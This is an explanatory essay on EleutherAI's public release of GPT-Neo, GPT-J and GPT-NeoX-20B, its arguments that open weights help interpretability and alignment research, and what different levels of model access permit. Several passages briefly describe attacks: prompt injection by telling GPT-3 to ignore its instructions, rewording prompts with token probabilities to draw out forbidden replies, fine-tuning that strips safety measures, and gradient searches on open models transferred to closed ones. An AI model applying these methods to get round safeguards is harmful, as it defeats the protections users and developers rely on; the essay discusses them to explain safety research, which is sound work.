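# EleutherAI's case for releasing large language models as a help to safety research

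## What did EleutherAI release, and what was the dispute?

EleutherAI is an AI research group that formed on Discord in July 2020. Its first aim was to build a public counterpart to GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had presented that spring. Between March 2021 and February 2022, its volunteers published three families of language models, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, which anyone could download for free. The companies with the strongest models kept theirs private, arguing mainly that public access would lead to harm. EleutherAI's members thought that researchers outside those companies needed such models for safety work, specifically interpretability (the study of how a model computes its outputs) and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend).

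### Language models, weights and APIs

A language model takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. It computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next (GPT-NeoX-20B has 50,257 tokens). The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the text is as long as the user wants. Researchers call models that work this way autoregressive. In its notes for users of GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI warns that the most likely next token may not produce an accurate statement. It adds that the model will not respond as ChatGPT does, because ChatGPT was trained further to follow instructions.

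A language model makes its predictions through a long chain of arithmetic on the input, using numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time, over billions of tokens, until the predictions come closer to real text. The learned numbers are the model's weights. Developers state a model's size as its parameter count because ability has tended to rise with it fairly regularly. GPT-NeoX-20B has 20,554,567,680 parameters. At two bytes each, they fill about 41 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk, though running the model takes much more powerful hardware.

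An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the training data and code are also public. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately, read the intermediate numbers it computes, change it by training it further (fine-tuning), and keep the copy permanently. The usual commercial alternative is an API, which lets users send text over a network to the owner's computers and get text back, while the weights stay with the owner. The owner can charge for each request, turn customers away, and alter or withdraw the model. API access is one kind of structured access, which means controlled use of a model instead of publishing its weights.

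EleutherAI's researchers had trouble studying GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) compared their model with the GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold, but they could afford to test OpenAI's models only without worked examples. OpenAI had not confirmed how large those models were, so the team relied on estimates by one of its members, Leo Gao: 350 million parameters for Ada, 1.3 billion for Babbage, 6.7 billion for Curie and 175 billion for DaVinci. OpenAI also kept its training text private, so the team could not find out whether GPT-3 did better on sums that had appeared often in that text, as other researchers had found for GPT-J.

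### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI had faced the question of release a year before GPT-3. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said it would withhold the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. It instead released a version with 124 million parameters (117 million by its first count), followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. OpenAI paused between releases to give people time to study each version, and it gave selected partners the larger ones early.

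OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 without its help, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. When it published the full weights, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although a partner institute had shown that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 write extremist propaganda. The lack of evidence may have meant that GPT-2 was harmless, or only that it was too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

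Opinion split at once over whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, responded to the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media to learn what was true, so developers had to weigh misuse before releasing anything. Two master's students who had rebuilt GPT-2 with no earlier experience in language modelling took the other side. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that many others could do the same and that large models were the best available means of countering machine-written text. OpenAI's results only partly supported the second point, because its own detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's output, which the company thought too low for a detector working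 alone.

Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Munich, had also rebuilt the model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he described training a 1.5-billion-parameter version for about a week on a large cluster of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July 2019 unless someone convinced him otherwise, but decided against it after talks with safety researchers. His decision was a modest test of restraint, since he reported in *Addendum* that his model performed significantly worse than OpenAI's. He made it available after OpenAI published the original, according to the copy of his project notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

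### GPT-3 and the founding of EleutherAI

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every input). Its most striking ability was learning a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions for comparison, including models with 1.3, 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. It opened a paid API in June but did not release any of the models' weights.

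The largest working model of this kind that outsiders could download was still GPT-2, which was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. The larger public models were poor substitutes. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, has a different design, meant for turning one text into another. Megatron-11B was nominally available, but Black and colleagues could not get it to run with its released code.

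EleutherAI began with a half-serious exchange on someone else's Discord server, according to a retrospective it published a year later. Leahy mused about training a very large model, another member replied "this but unironically", and a few enthusiasts set up their own server. They first called it LibreAI, then took a name from *eleutheria*, Greek for liberty. EleutherAI names Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as its founders. Leahy still had free use of TPUs through the Google programme he had used for GPT-2, and without them the group would have had nothing to train on. A year after holding back his copy of GPT-2, he was helping to build a public model of roughly GPT-3's ability.

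### The Pile and GPT-Neo

OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training text, so EleutherAI assembled its own dataset, the Pile. Gao and colleagues presented it in *The Pile* (1 January 2021). It contained 825.18 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including 14 new datasets. The largest source was a filtered web scrape, at 227 GiB. The others included research papers, patents, court opinions, program code, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, film subtitles, books and Enron emails. GPT-3's training data, by comparison, came from web pages, books and Wikipedia. Models of GPT-2's size trained on the Pile did markedly better across many kinds of text than those trained only on web scrapes. Part of the book collection came from a pirate site, and EleutherAI began to take down some of the components when copyright disputes over the Pile escalated in 2023.

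The day after the paper appeared, Stella Biderman, a leading member of EleutherAI, announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud company. CoreWeave would lend the group enough GPUs (the graphics processors used for most AI training) to train a model of GPT-3's size. Neither side would pay the other. EleutherAI would prominently thank the company, make a compressed version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

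While work continued on the new code for those GPUs, the group used its TPUs to train two smaller GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Members thought of them as practice and left the finished models on their hard drives for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. The larger was nearly twice the size of GPT-2. The two models were the same sizes as two of OpenAI's small GPT-3 versions, but the release message included no test scores to show whether they performed as well. The full GPT-3 had about 65 times as many parameters as the larger model. Even so, the response surprised the group. By July, people had downloaded its models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models.

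### GPT-J-6B

A worldwide GPU shortage then delayed the CoreWeave project. In the meantime, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki trained a model with 6 billion parameters on spare TPUs, using simpler training code that Wang had written. EleutherAI released it as GPT-J-6B in June 2021. It was more than twice the size of the largest comparable English model the public could download before then, the group's own GPT-Neo 2.7B. This was proportionally the largest increase of the three releases. A Chinese model, PanGu-α, had come out that spring with 13 billion parameters.

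GPT-J also brought the first rough parity with a product that OpenAI was selling. Wang wrote in his release message that it performed on par with both the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and the Curie model on the API, and later tests by Black and colleagues supported this. On most language tests, GPT-J and Curie scored within a few points of each other, with neither consistently ahead. DaVinci, the full GPT-3, was still clearly better than both.

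### GPT-NeoX-20B

CoreWeave's cluster was ready in the second half of 2021. Black and colleagues trained the next model on twelve servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, 96 in all, for 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks. They had meant to finish by the end of the year, after one pass through the Pile. The model was still improving then, so they started a second pass and stopped in late January. It had 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the 175 billion the group's code could handle by then. The hardware shortage had already delayed the project by most of a year.

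EleutherAI (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February 2022 and published the weights on 9 February, under a licence that allowed commercial use. During the week in between, people could use the model only through a paid service that CoreWeave helped to run, an arrangement meant to thank CoreWeave for donating the GPUs. Two months earlier, researchers at Meta had published their FairSeq models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. GPT-NeoX-20B was therefore about 50% larger than the largest earlier public English model of this type, a smaller increase than GPT-J had made.

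The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Black and colleagues measured with no worked examples in the prompt. The sizes of the two OpenAI models are Gao's estimates.

| Test | Curie (6.7B) | GPT-J-6B | FairSeq 13B | GPT-NeoX-20B | DaVinci (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 69.3 | 68.3 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (choose the sensible continuation) | 50.5 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
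| ARC Challenge (hard school science questions) | 33.4 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 19.6 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 25.9 | 40.9 |

GPT-NeoX-20B falls between Curie and DaVinci on every row. It is close to DaVinci at predicting ordinary text but well behind at recalling facts. Its arithmetic results were mixed. It scored 68% on two-digit subtraction, against 58% for DaVinci and 8% for Curie, but only 10% on three-digit addition, against 34% for DaVinci. Black and colleagues suspected that the good results came from the many equations in the Pile, and they warned against reading them as a sign of better reasoning.

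The new model did better than Meta's 13-billion-parameter model on 22 of 32 tests, worse on four and about the same on the rest. EleutherAI's announcement had made it look weaker. In a second retrospective, EleutherAI blamed a bug in the code that joined the model's separately stored pieces, and said the model had never really trailed Meta's on tests such as LAMBADA and HellaSwag. That is right for LAMBADA, but the model still trailed Meta's on HellaSwag in the corrected figures.

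The group had also saved checkpoints, copies of the weights from different points in training, and offered them to anyone who wanted to study how the model developed. By the time of that second retrospective, it had received no serious requests for them. Its next attempt to interest researchers in the training process was Pythia, a set of smaller models released in December 2022. By the time of the retrospective, GPT-NeoX-20B was also no longer the largest public model of its kind. It was tied for sixth with two others, and the largest had as many parameters as GPT-3.

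### The dispute

Black and colleagues argued that public weights would let safety and ethics researchers do work they otherwise couldn't, and that this benefit outweighed the risk of speeding up the development of more capable AI. Developers who withheld their models feared that public weights would also reach people who meant harm. The dispute is over whether the safety benefits of publishing such models outweigh the dangers.

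## What reasons did EleutherAI give?

EleutherAI gave its reasons for publishing weights in an interview in January 2021, a blog post later that year and the paper on GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. From the start it argued that large models would spread regardless of what it did, and that safety researchers outside the big companies should have access to them. Over time it said more about who would gain from the weights, who might misuse them, and when its argument would no longer apply.

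### Leahy's interview in January 2021

When Connor Leahy spoke to VentureBeat, a technology news site, EleutherAI had published the Pile but no models, and hoped to finish a model similar to GPT-3 by August. Leahy disagreed that releasing such a model would directly worsen political polarisation. He said anyone who wanted to spread extremist views would find it cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm (a business that pays people to post under false names), as autocratic governments already did.

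He also called cheap GPT-3-type models "part of an inevitable trend" in the falling price of convincing digital content, and he expected the trend to continue whether or not EleutherAI released anything. But the group could influence who got to study the models. He wanted people with few resources, especially academics, to have them, partly so that they could investigate problems such as the biases that models pick up from their training text.

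Leahy's two remarks about cost are hard to reconcile, because if convincing text keeps getting cheaper to produce, hiring a troll farm will not remain the cheaper option for long. He also conceded that small groups would not keep up with the largest models, because whoever has the biggest computer will train the biggest model. He expected GPT-3-type models to become a commodity while the best models stayed with the richest developers.

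### Safety research needs large models

EleutherAI made the case at greater length in *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, a blog post that Black and colleagues credit to Leahy. The post mentions Wu Dao 2.0, a Chinese model unveiled at the start of June 2021, so it dates from then or later. EleutherAI wrote that it had discussed the risks and benefits extensively and was "by now quite certain" that building and releasing a GPT-3-like model was good for society on balance, because it would lead to more safety research.

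EleutherAI's main reason was that some important safety work requires large, already trained models. It took seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) would be a scaled-up transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, with no radically new ideas. If so, researchers could learn something about the dangerous system before anyone built it by experimenting on existing models. Interpretability researchers need the model itself for this, and some abilities show up clearly only in large models. EleutherAI cited GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

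Black and colleagues gave more specific reasons in the February 2022 technical report. They granted that some alignment research needs only an API. But interpretability researchers have to inspect and change a model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input), and many methods for controlling a model or making it more robust involve training it further. They also wanted models as close to the cutting edge as possible. They wrote that researchers can sometimes extrapolate from small models, but cannot study many properties of transformative AI in models that barely form coherent sentences.

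In the 2021 post, EleutherAI also said it was "quite confident" that models of GPT-3's scale could not end the world, because GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over. It therefore thought researchers had a chance to work on safety before models became truly dangerous.

A year without disaster is decent evidence about what GPT-3 would do by itself, but weaker evidence about what people could do with private copies, because until then the public had reached GPT-3 only through OpenAI's API. EleutherAI was ruling out only the worst outcome and accepted that lesser harms were real. When CoreWeave announced GPT-NeoX-20B, it quoted Leahy as saying that spam, astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns) and chatbot addiction were clear harms that such models could already cause. He still thought the benefits for safety research outweighed the risks.

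### Most of the damage was already done

EleutherAI also argued that withholding a model would give very little protection. It said that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. It also relied on scaling laws, the finding that a language model's performance improves along a predictable curve as developers add parameters. If the curve held, a well-funded organisation could get the same capability by spending more money. EleutherAI cited OpenAI's estimate that its lead over replications would last about six months at best.

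The 99% figure came with no calculation, so it is best read as "nearly all". A later study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, gives some support to the idea behind it. The study found that, in the cases examined, publicity about GPT-3's capabilities did more than anything else to speed up the development of similar models. The main obstacle for developers was access to computing power, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise, neither of which a published paper provides.

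The post also made a claim that scaling laws don't support. If "random volunteers on the internet" could build such a model in their free time on donated hardware, EleutherAI argued, "then just about anyone can". This doesn't follow, because the volunteers could write code for training models of GPT-3's size, which few people can do. Even with hardware lent by Google and CoreWeave, they ended with a model about a ninth of that size. Rethink Priorities ranked sponsored computing power as the second most important factor in speeding up such projects. EleutherAI had shown that a skilled group with a generous sponsor could get part of the way to GPT-3's size.

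Its other examples were six models, all from large organisations: Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Huawei, the South Korean internet company Naver and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG predate the GPT-3 paper, so it cannot have inspired them. They are better evidence that big companies were already building large language models.

The claim that nobody can stop the spread of large models also conflicts with EleutherAI's main reason for releasing them. If just about anyone could train a large model, poorly funded researchers would not need EleutherAI to do it for them. Black and colleagues were more realistic in 2022, when they wrote that the engineering and capital required often put such models beyond the reach of small labs and independent researchers. The same must be true of small-time wrongdoers. The claim therefore covers companies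 and governments, but EleutherAI needs a separate argument for people who gain access only because of a release.

EleutherAI expected the damage from language models to be heavy-tailed, and guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause over 99% of it. If those actors can all train their own models, publishing weights can only increase the damage done by everyone else, which is less than 1% of the total. But EleutherAI offered no data for these numbers, and it assumed that the most dangerous actors would also be the best funded. A small group with violent aims and little money would not fit that assumption.

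### Security through obscurity and the Photoshop comparison

The post's remaining reason concerned disinformation. EleutherAI worried about society's "epistemic commons", the shared means by which people work out what is true. It saw language models as only the latest tool for attacking these commons. It argued that limiting access to the models would leave the underlying weakness in place and hamper the people trying to develop countermeasures. It accused large corporations of security theatre, because they could put a model behind a paid API at almost no cost and claim to have contributed to safety, while cheap troll farms and social media algorithms did more serious damage.

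EleutherAI summed this up with a slogan from computer security: "Security through obscurity is not security." Engineers use the phrase for defences that work only as long as attackers don't know how a system is built. They distrust such defences because secrets leak, and because outsiders can't find and report flaws in a design they can't see. GPT-3 doesn't fit this pattern well, because OpenAI had described the model's design in its paper and withheld the weights, which restricted access to the model more than it hid how the model was built. The slogan is a good reason to study how people use machine-written text to deceive. To argue that restricting the models achieves nothing, EleutherAI relied on its claim that nobody could keep them from determined actors.

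EleutherAI also called language models a "Photoshop for text". Society had coped with doctored photographs without banning Photoshop or restricting research on image manipulation, and EleutherAI thought society should treat language models the same way. The comparison is a good argument for research, since people who want to detect fakes need to know how others make them.

The Photoshop comparison gives weaker support for release. Adobe sold Photoshop to anyone who could pay, and buyers ran it on their own computers, where Adobe had no say over each picture. Published weights resemble Photoshop in that respect more than an API does. However, Adobe kept the source code of its current versions private, and researchers learned to detect doctored pictures without it. OpenAI wasn't proposing a ban on language models, as it was selling access to GPT-3. The comparison supports letting many people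 use language models and study what they produce. The argument that researchers need to see inside the models has to rest on interpretability research.

The comparison also assumes that people will adapt to fake text as they did to fake pictures, which The Gradient's essay on GPT-2 had already disputed.

### What the GPT-NeoX-20B paper added

Black and colleagues published a report on the release in February 2022, revised it that spring, and presented the revision at a workshop in May. The February report dealt almost entirely with alignment. In the revision, they also argued that AI ethics researchers, who study the effects of present systems, needed access to large models. The companies that owned the models often restricted independent evaluation so heavily that it was impossible. By their count, GPT-NeoX-20B was the thirteenth-largest dense language model, and the only larger one the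 public could use was GPT-3, through a paid API. To show that access helped research, they cited seven studies that earlier public models had made possible.

The revised paper also adds an argument about who does harm. Black and colleagues pointed out that developers who opposed release wanted to keep the models from other people but weren't proposing to stop using them themselves. The paper dismisses this position because the companies and governments rich enough to train large models are "overwhelmingly more likely" to do large-scale harm with one than a random individual is.

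Even if this is true, it doesn't settle the matter. Companies and governments that can train their own models have them with or without EleutherAI, so a release changes only what everyone else can do. A random individual is also the wrong unit of comparison, because a release reaches a great many people at once. If, for illustration, a company were ten thousand times as likely as a random individual to do large-scale harm, a hundred thousand individuals with copies would together still be about ten times as likely to do it as that company. EleutherAI needed to show that all the newcomers together would do little harm, and the comparison with companies doesn't show that.

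Black and colleagues expected the release to mainly help people with less money and infrastructure, and called this a key factor in their decision. The organisations pushing hardest for more capable AI already had stronger models and would learn little from GPT-NeoX-20B. They also employed far fewer people to work on ethics and alignment than on new capabilities.

The paper gives no comparable estimate for people outside those organisations, who might also use free weights mostly to build products. CoreWeave, EleutherAI's sponsor, had such a use in mind. VentureBeat reported that the company offered its hardware in exchange for an open model that its customers could use and serve.

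### Five directions for alignment research

Black and colleagues didn't think that GPT-NeoX-20B itself was the system anyone needed to align. They hoped it would serve as a public platform for experiments whose results might carry over to later, more dangerous systems. Black and colleagues listed five directions they considered promising:

- Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, step by step, how a trained model does its tasks. Researchers hope to find faulty or deceptive processes in a model before they cause failures in the world.
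- A language model could serve as a reward model. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a system to earn a high score, and a reward model can supply that score in place of human judges. A model that has learned to predict human writing may also have learned a good deal about human values, so the system might find its scores harder to game.
- Researchers could prompt or fine-tune a model to split a problem into steps, or to write out an "internal monologue" that people can read. Black and colleagues warned that the monologue might have little to do with how the model actually reaches its decisions.
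- Given a suitable prompt, such as a story about a character pursuing a goal, a language model can simulate an agent. Researchers could test whether simulated agents are less prone than other AI agents to seek power, or to keep pursuing a measure after it has stopped reflecting the real goal. They may also be less competent than agents trained by reinforcement learning.
- Researchers could use language models as tools for alignment work itself, to brainstorm, to help with writing, or even to draft papers for people to review. Black and colleagues noted that the same tools might speed up capabilities research.

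Interpretability research requires the weights, and researchers who want to train a reward model further need either the weights or an owner who will run the training for them. Researchers can begin on the last three items on the list by sending prompts to an API, so those items support affordable access to a capable model more than publishing one. Cost was an obstacle at the time, even for EleutherAI's own team.

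### Objections and replies

The objection EleutherAI took most seriously was that public weights might help people make AI more capable, leaving less time to solve alignment. Black and colleagues acknowledged this risk in February 2022. They answered that halting all capabilities research seemed infeasible, so the sensible course was to do work that advanced alignment more than capabilities. They expected GPT-NeoX-20B to add little to capabilities because it was well behind the state of the art. They also thought the most valuable piece of knowledge, that scaling up language models worked at all, was already public.

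In an online discussion of the report, an EleutherAI member argued that the group's models were too far behind the frontier to contribute much to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). The member also thought there was a significant chance that alignment research would need to use large language models for its results to apply to such a system. A sceptic agreed that the model would help safety research but pointed out that researchers with no interest in alignment could also benefit from it.

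The member's argument is convincing about the leading laboratories, but the sceptic's point applies to everyone else who works on capabilities. Start-ups, hobbyists and university groups with no large model of their own could use the weights as easily as alignment researchers. Whether the release did more for alignment than for capabilities depends on how many people used it for each, which nobody could know in 2022.

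Another objection was that even if a 20-billion-parameter model was safe to publish, releasing it might encourage other developers to publish more dangerous ones. Leahy had faced a similar worry in 2019 over his copy of GPT-2. The sceptic in 2022 asked how far developers should go in opening up closed models for alignment research. EleutherAI's members never named a stopping point, though they did set some limits on their argument.

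### The limits EleutherAI set

EleutherAI gave its clearest limit on release in the 2021 post, where it wrote that it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", with perhaps a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might be capable of. Such a model would be about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and nearly 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. The example gives no rule for models between those sizes.

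EleutherAI was willing to publish models of a size whose behaviour people had already seen. This fits its reply about acceleration, which also depended on being behind the leaders. It conflicts, however, with the wish for models as close as possible to the cutting edge. Safety researchers can learn more from a public model that is closer to the frontier, but EleutherAI's assurances about its risks are also weaker.

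Black and colleagues wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and urged anyone considering the release of a powerful model to think carefully about what to release, how and when. They didn't list the circumstances there, but the surrounding argument shows they meant that stronger models already existed, the basic method was public, and the people who stood to gain most had little money. Circumstances like these can change after a release, and if a later discovery made GPT-NeoX-20B more dangerous than its makers expected, they couldn't recall the copies.

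In the documentation for GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues also told users not to deploy the model as it was or let it interact with people unsupervised. They told anyone building on it to assess its risks and biases themselves, but the licence did not enforce any of these instructions.

### The argument as six claims

EleutherAI made six claims across the interview, the post and the paper, though it never set them out as a list. Later evidence can support or weaken each one.

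1. Some important safety research requires a model's weights. Discoveries that researchers made by reading or changing a model's internals, and could not have made through an API, would support this. It would lose force if outsiders learned the same things from prompts alone, or if companies gave them enough access to the internals of private models.

2. Size matters, because small models lack some of the properties that safety researchers need to study. Findings that appear in GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B but not in GPT-2 would be good evidence. If most of the useful results came from GPT-2, EleutherAI's larger models were less necessary than it thought. Results from 20 billion parameters might also fail to carry over to much larger models, which would mean that EleutherAI was right about size but had not built a big enough model.

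3. Models of GPT-3's size are not catastrophically dangerous. Years of public use without a catastrophe would support this, though only weakly for any abilities that people had yet to draw out of the models. A disaster that someone caused with downloaded weights would refute it, and a discovery that cheap further training gave such models dangerous new skills would cast doubt on it.

4. Nobody can stop the spread of such models. The best evidence would be several developers building comparable models within a short time, without using EleutherAI's code, data or weights. Long delays would count against the claim, as would failed projects and replications that depended on EleutherAI's work.

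5. A few well-funded actors do most of the harm. Investigators could test this by tracing serious cases of misuse to their sources. If they mostly found governments and companies with models of their own, EleutherAI was right. It was wrong if individuals and small groups did substantial damage with public weights.

6. A release helps outsiders more than it helps the leading developers. Studies by academics and independent researchers who had no other large model to work on would support this. Heavy use of the weights or code by the leading laboratories would count against it. Heavy use by small companies would still fit the claim as worded, but would do little for the safety case if they were only building products.

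EleutherAI could still have a case if only one of its two claims about danger were true. If anyone who wants a model can get one elsewhere, publishing another adds little danger. If only rich actors do serious harm, giving weights to everyone else adds little danger, even when they could not have got a model any other way. If both claims are false, the release gave a harmful tool to people who would otherwise have gone without, and the research would have to be valuable enough to make up for it. The first claim also weakens EleutherAI's argument that the release helps research, since a model helps researchers less if they could soon have got one elsewhere.

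## Which safety research needs a model's weights?

In its 2021 post, EleutherAI claimed that some important safety research "can only be done with access to large, pretrained models". Access can mean anything from typing in questions to having a copy of the model. The case for publishing weights depends on which research requires them. It also depends on whether the companies that owned the models could have let outsiders do that research without publishing the weights, and whether they did.

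### Levels of access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) classifies the ways researchers interact with language models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) identifies which testing techniques each kind of access permits. The levels of access, from shallowest to deepest, are roughly as follows.

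With only a model's text output, researchers can measure how often it answers correctly, repeats a stereotype or refuses a dangerous request. They send prompts and read the replies, ideally using software that can do this thousands of times.

Some APIs also return token probabilities, which show how likely each candidate for the next token was. Researchers can use these to see how close the model came to a different answer, without estimating it from many replies. People who test safeguards can reword a prompt step by step, using the probabilities to find and keep the changes that make a forbidden reply more likely.

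In fine-tuning through an API, a user supplies training examples, the owner trains a private version of the model on them, and the user sends prompts to that version. Researchers can use this to find abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. Researchers who want to change the training objective need a more flexible service.

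Researchers who can read a model's activations can study its workings directly, for example by training a probe, a small classifier that looks for a particular piece of information in the activations. If they can also overwrite the activations, they can set part of the model to zero and see what it can no longer do. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor who has only text can look for cases where the model answers conservatives and liberals differently, but finding none is weak evidence that it treats them alike. The auditor would have better evidence if no classifier could tell from the activations which kind of user the model was answering.

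Gradients measure how much a model's output would change if someone slightly altered a weight, an activation or part of the input. Developers use them to train models, and testers use them to search for inputs that make a model fail. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were private, came from running such a search on an open model and trying the results on them.

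A researcher with the full weights can do all of this and also edit the weights directly, as some researchers did with GPT-J. The model's owner can't change the researcher's copy, so others can repeat the work later.

A developer can publish a model's final weights but keep its training checkpoints and training data private. Checkpoints let researchers follow how an ability develops during training. The data lets them check whether a model has memorised a passage or has already seen the questions in a test. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that, without the data, it was hard to know what to conclude from a worrying behaviour, because the model might have copied it from the training text or generalised from something else it had learned.

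### What an API is enough for

An API suits the study of behaviour because researchers see the same kind of output as users. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an audit needs at least API access. Auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly, and the results accurately show how it would behave in practice.

Researchers did this kind of work on GPT-3. Black and colleagues used the API to compare it with GPT-NeoX-20B on standard tests. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro showed in 2022 that a user could make GPT-3 stop following its instructions by telling it to ignore them, an attack known as prompt injection. A bias test also needs only the API, since the researcher sends pairs of prompts that differ only in the group of people they mention and compares the completions.

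Application developers also experimented with prompts to try to keep GPT-3 to a single subject. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes one that began with two mathematics questions and their answers, followed by a question about American politics and a polite refusal, and then the user's own question. Developers hoped GPT-3 would continue the pattern and answer only questions about mathematics. Anyone could test whether it did by reading the replies.

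Bucknall and Trager surveyed 66 papers published between 2020 and April 2023 to see how safety researchers had obtained their models. They started with the work of five AI organisations and added papers that cited it.

| Research area | API only | Open model | Model built in-house | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| Alignment | 0 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
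| Robustness | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

None of the 25 interpretability papers or 19 alignment papers relied on an API alone, and most of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning. In-house models were common partly because the sample began with companies that had their own models. The 18 papers by academics are a better guide to what outsiders used. Ten studied open models, five used an API, two used a mixture and one used a model built in-house.

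Even behavioural studies were harder because the companies kept information about their models private. Bucknall and Trager quote a team that couldn't compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, because it couldn't tell whether that training was the only difference between them.

### The logit lens

Some questions about a model can't be answered from its output, such as how its prediction forms inside the network. In 2020, a pseudonymous blogger used GPT-2 to introduce a simple way to study this, called the logit lens.

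A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and every layer adds its own contribution to that list. If h_l is the hidden state at layer l, and F_l is the computation the layer performs, the next state is:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

After the last layer, the model normalises the state, rescaling its numbers to a standard range. It then multiplies the result by its output matrix, W_U, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. A final step turns the scores into probabilities.

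The logit lens applies the normalisation (LN) and the output matrix to the state of an earlier layer:

logits = W_U · LN(h_l)

The logit lens skips the layers after a chosen point and shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. This can work because all the layers add to the same running total, so an early state may already be in roughly the form that the output matrix takes as input.

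Suppose a normalised state has only two numbers and the vocabulary only three tokens. The output matrix has the row (1, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "Rome" and (−1, 1) for "the". The prompt asks for the capital of France, and the final state is (2, 1). Multiplying the state by each row and adding up the products gives Paris a score of 3, Rome 2 and "the" −1, which convert to probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. If the state at an earlier layer was (1, 0), the lens gives scores of 1, 1 and −1, or about 47%, 47% and 6%. At that layer the model had narrowed the answer to a city, but not yet to Paris.

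When the blogger applied the lens to GPT-2, the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer.

A text-only API doesn't permit this calculation, because it returns neither the hidden state nor the output matrix, and both are required. In the example, a model whose leading prediction was Paris from the first layer would return the same word as one whose leading prediction had switched between Paris and Rome. Token probabilities also describe only the last layer, though they can reveal some facts about a closed model, such as the size of its hidden state, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Asking the model to explain its answer is no substitute, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

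### The tuned lens

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on GPT-Neo. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), whose team included several EleutherAI members, set out to fix it. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, even a modified lens that kept the model's last layer produced nothing intelligible before layer 21. On BLOOM (another public model) and a small model from Meta's OPT family, the lens often just repeated the last input token.

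Belrose and colleagues found two likely causes. By skipping the later layers, the lens treats their contributions as zero, although they may add a similar amount to almost every state. The lens also assumes that every layer represents information in the same way, but the representation drifts from layer to layer. The tuned lens adds a correction for each problem:

logits = W_U · LN(A_l h_l + b_l)

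The list of numbers b_l stands in for what the skipped layers usually add. The matrix A_l translates the state from the form used at layer l into the form used at the last layer. Belrose and colleagues trained a separate A_l and b_l for each layer, without changing the model. Their training target was the model's own final prediction rather than the correct next token, so that training would not reward the lens for learning anything the model hadn't. Training a full set took less than an hour on a server with eight GPUs.

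The training also needed text similar to what the model had learned from. For EleutherAI's models, the researchers used a public part of the Pile that the developers had held back from training. Meta had not published the equivalent text for OPT, so the researchers depended on a member of the OPT team for the data, even though they had the model's weights.

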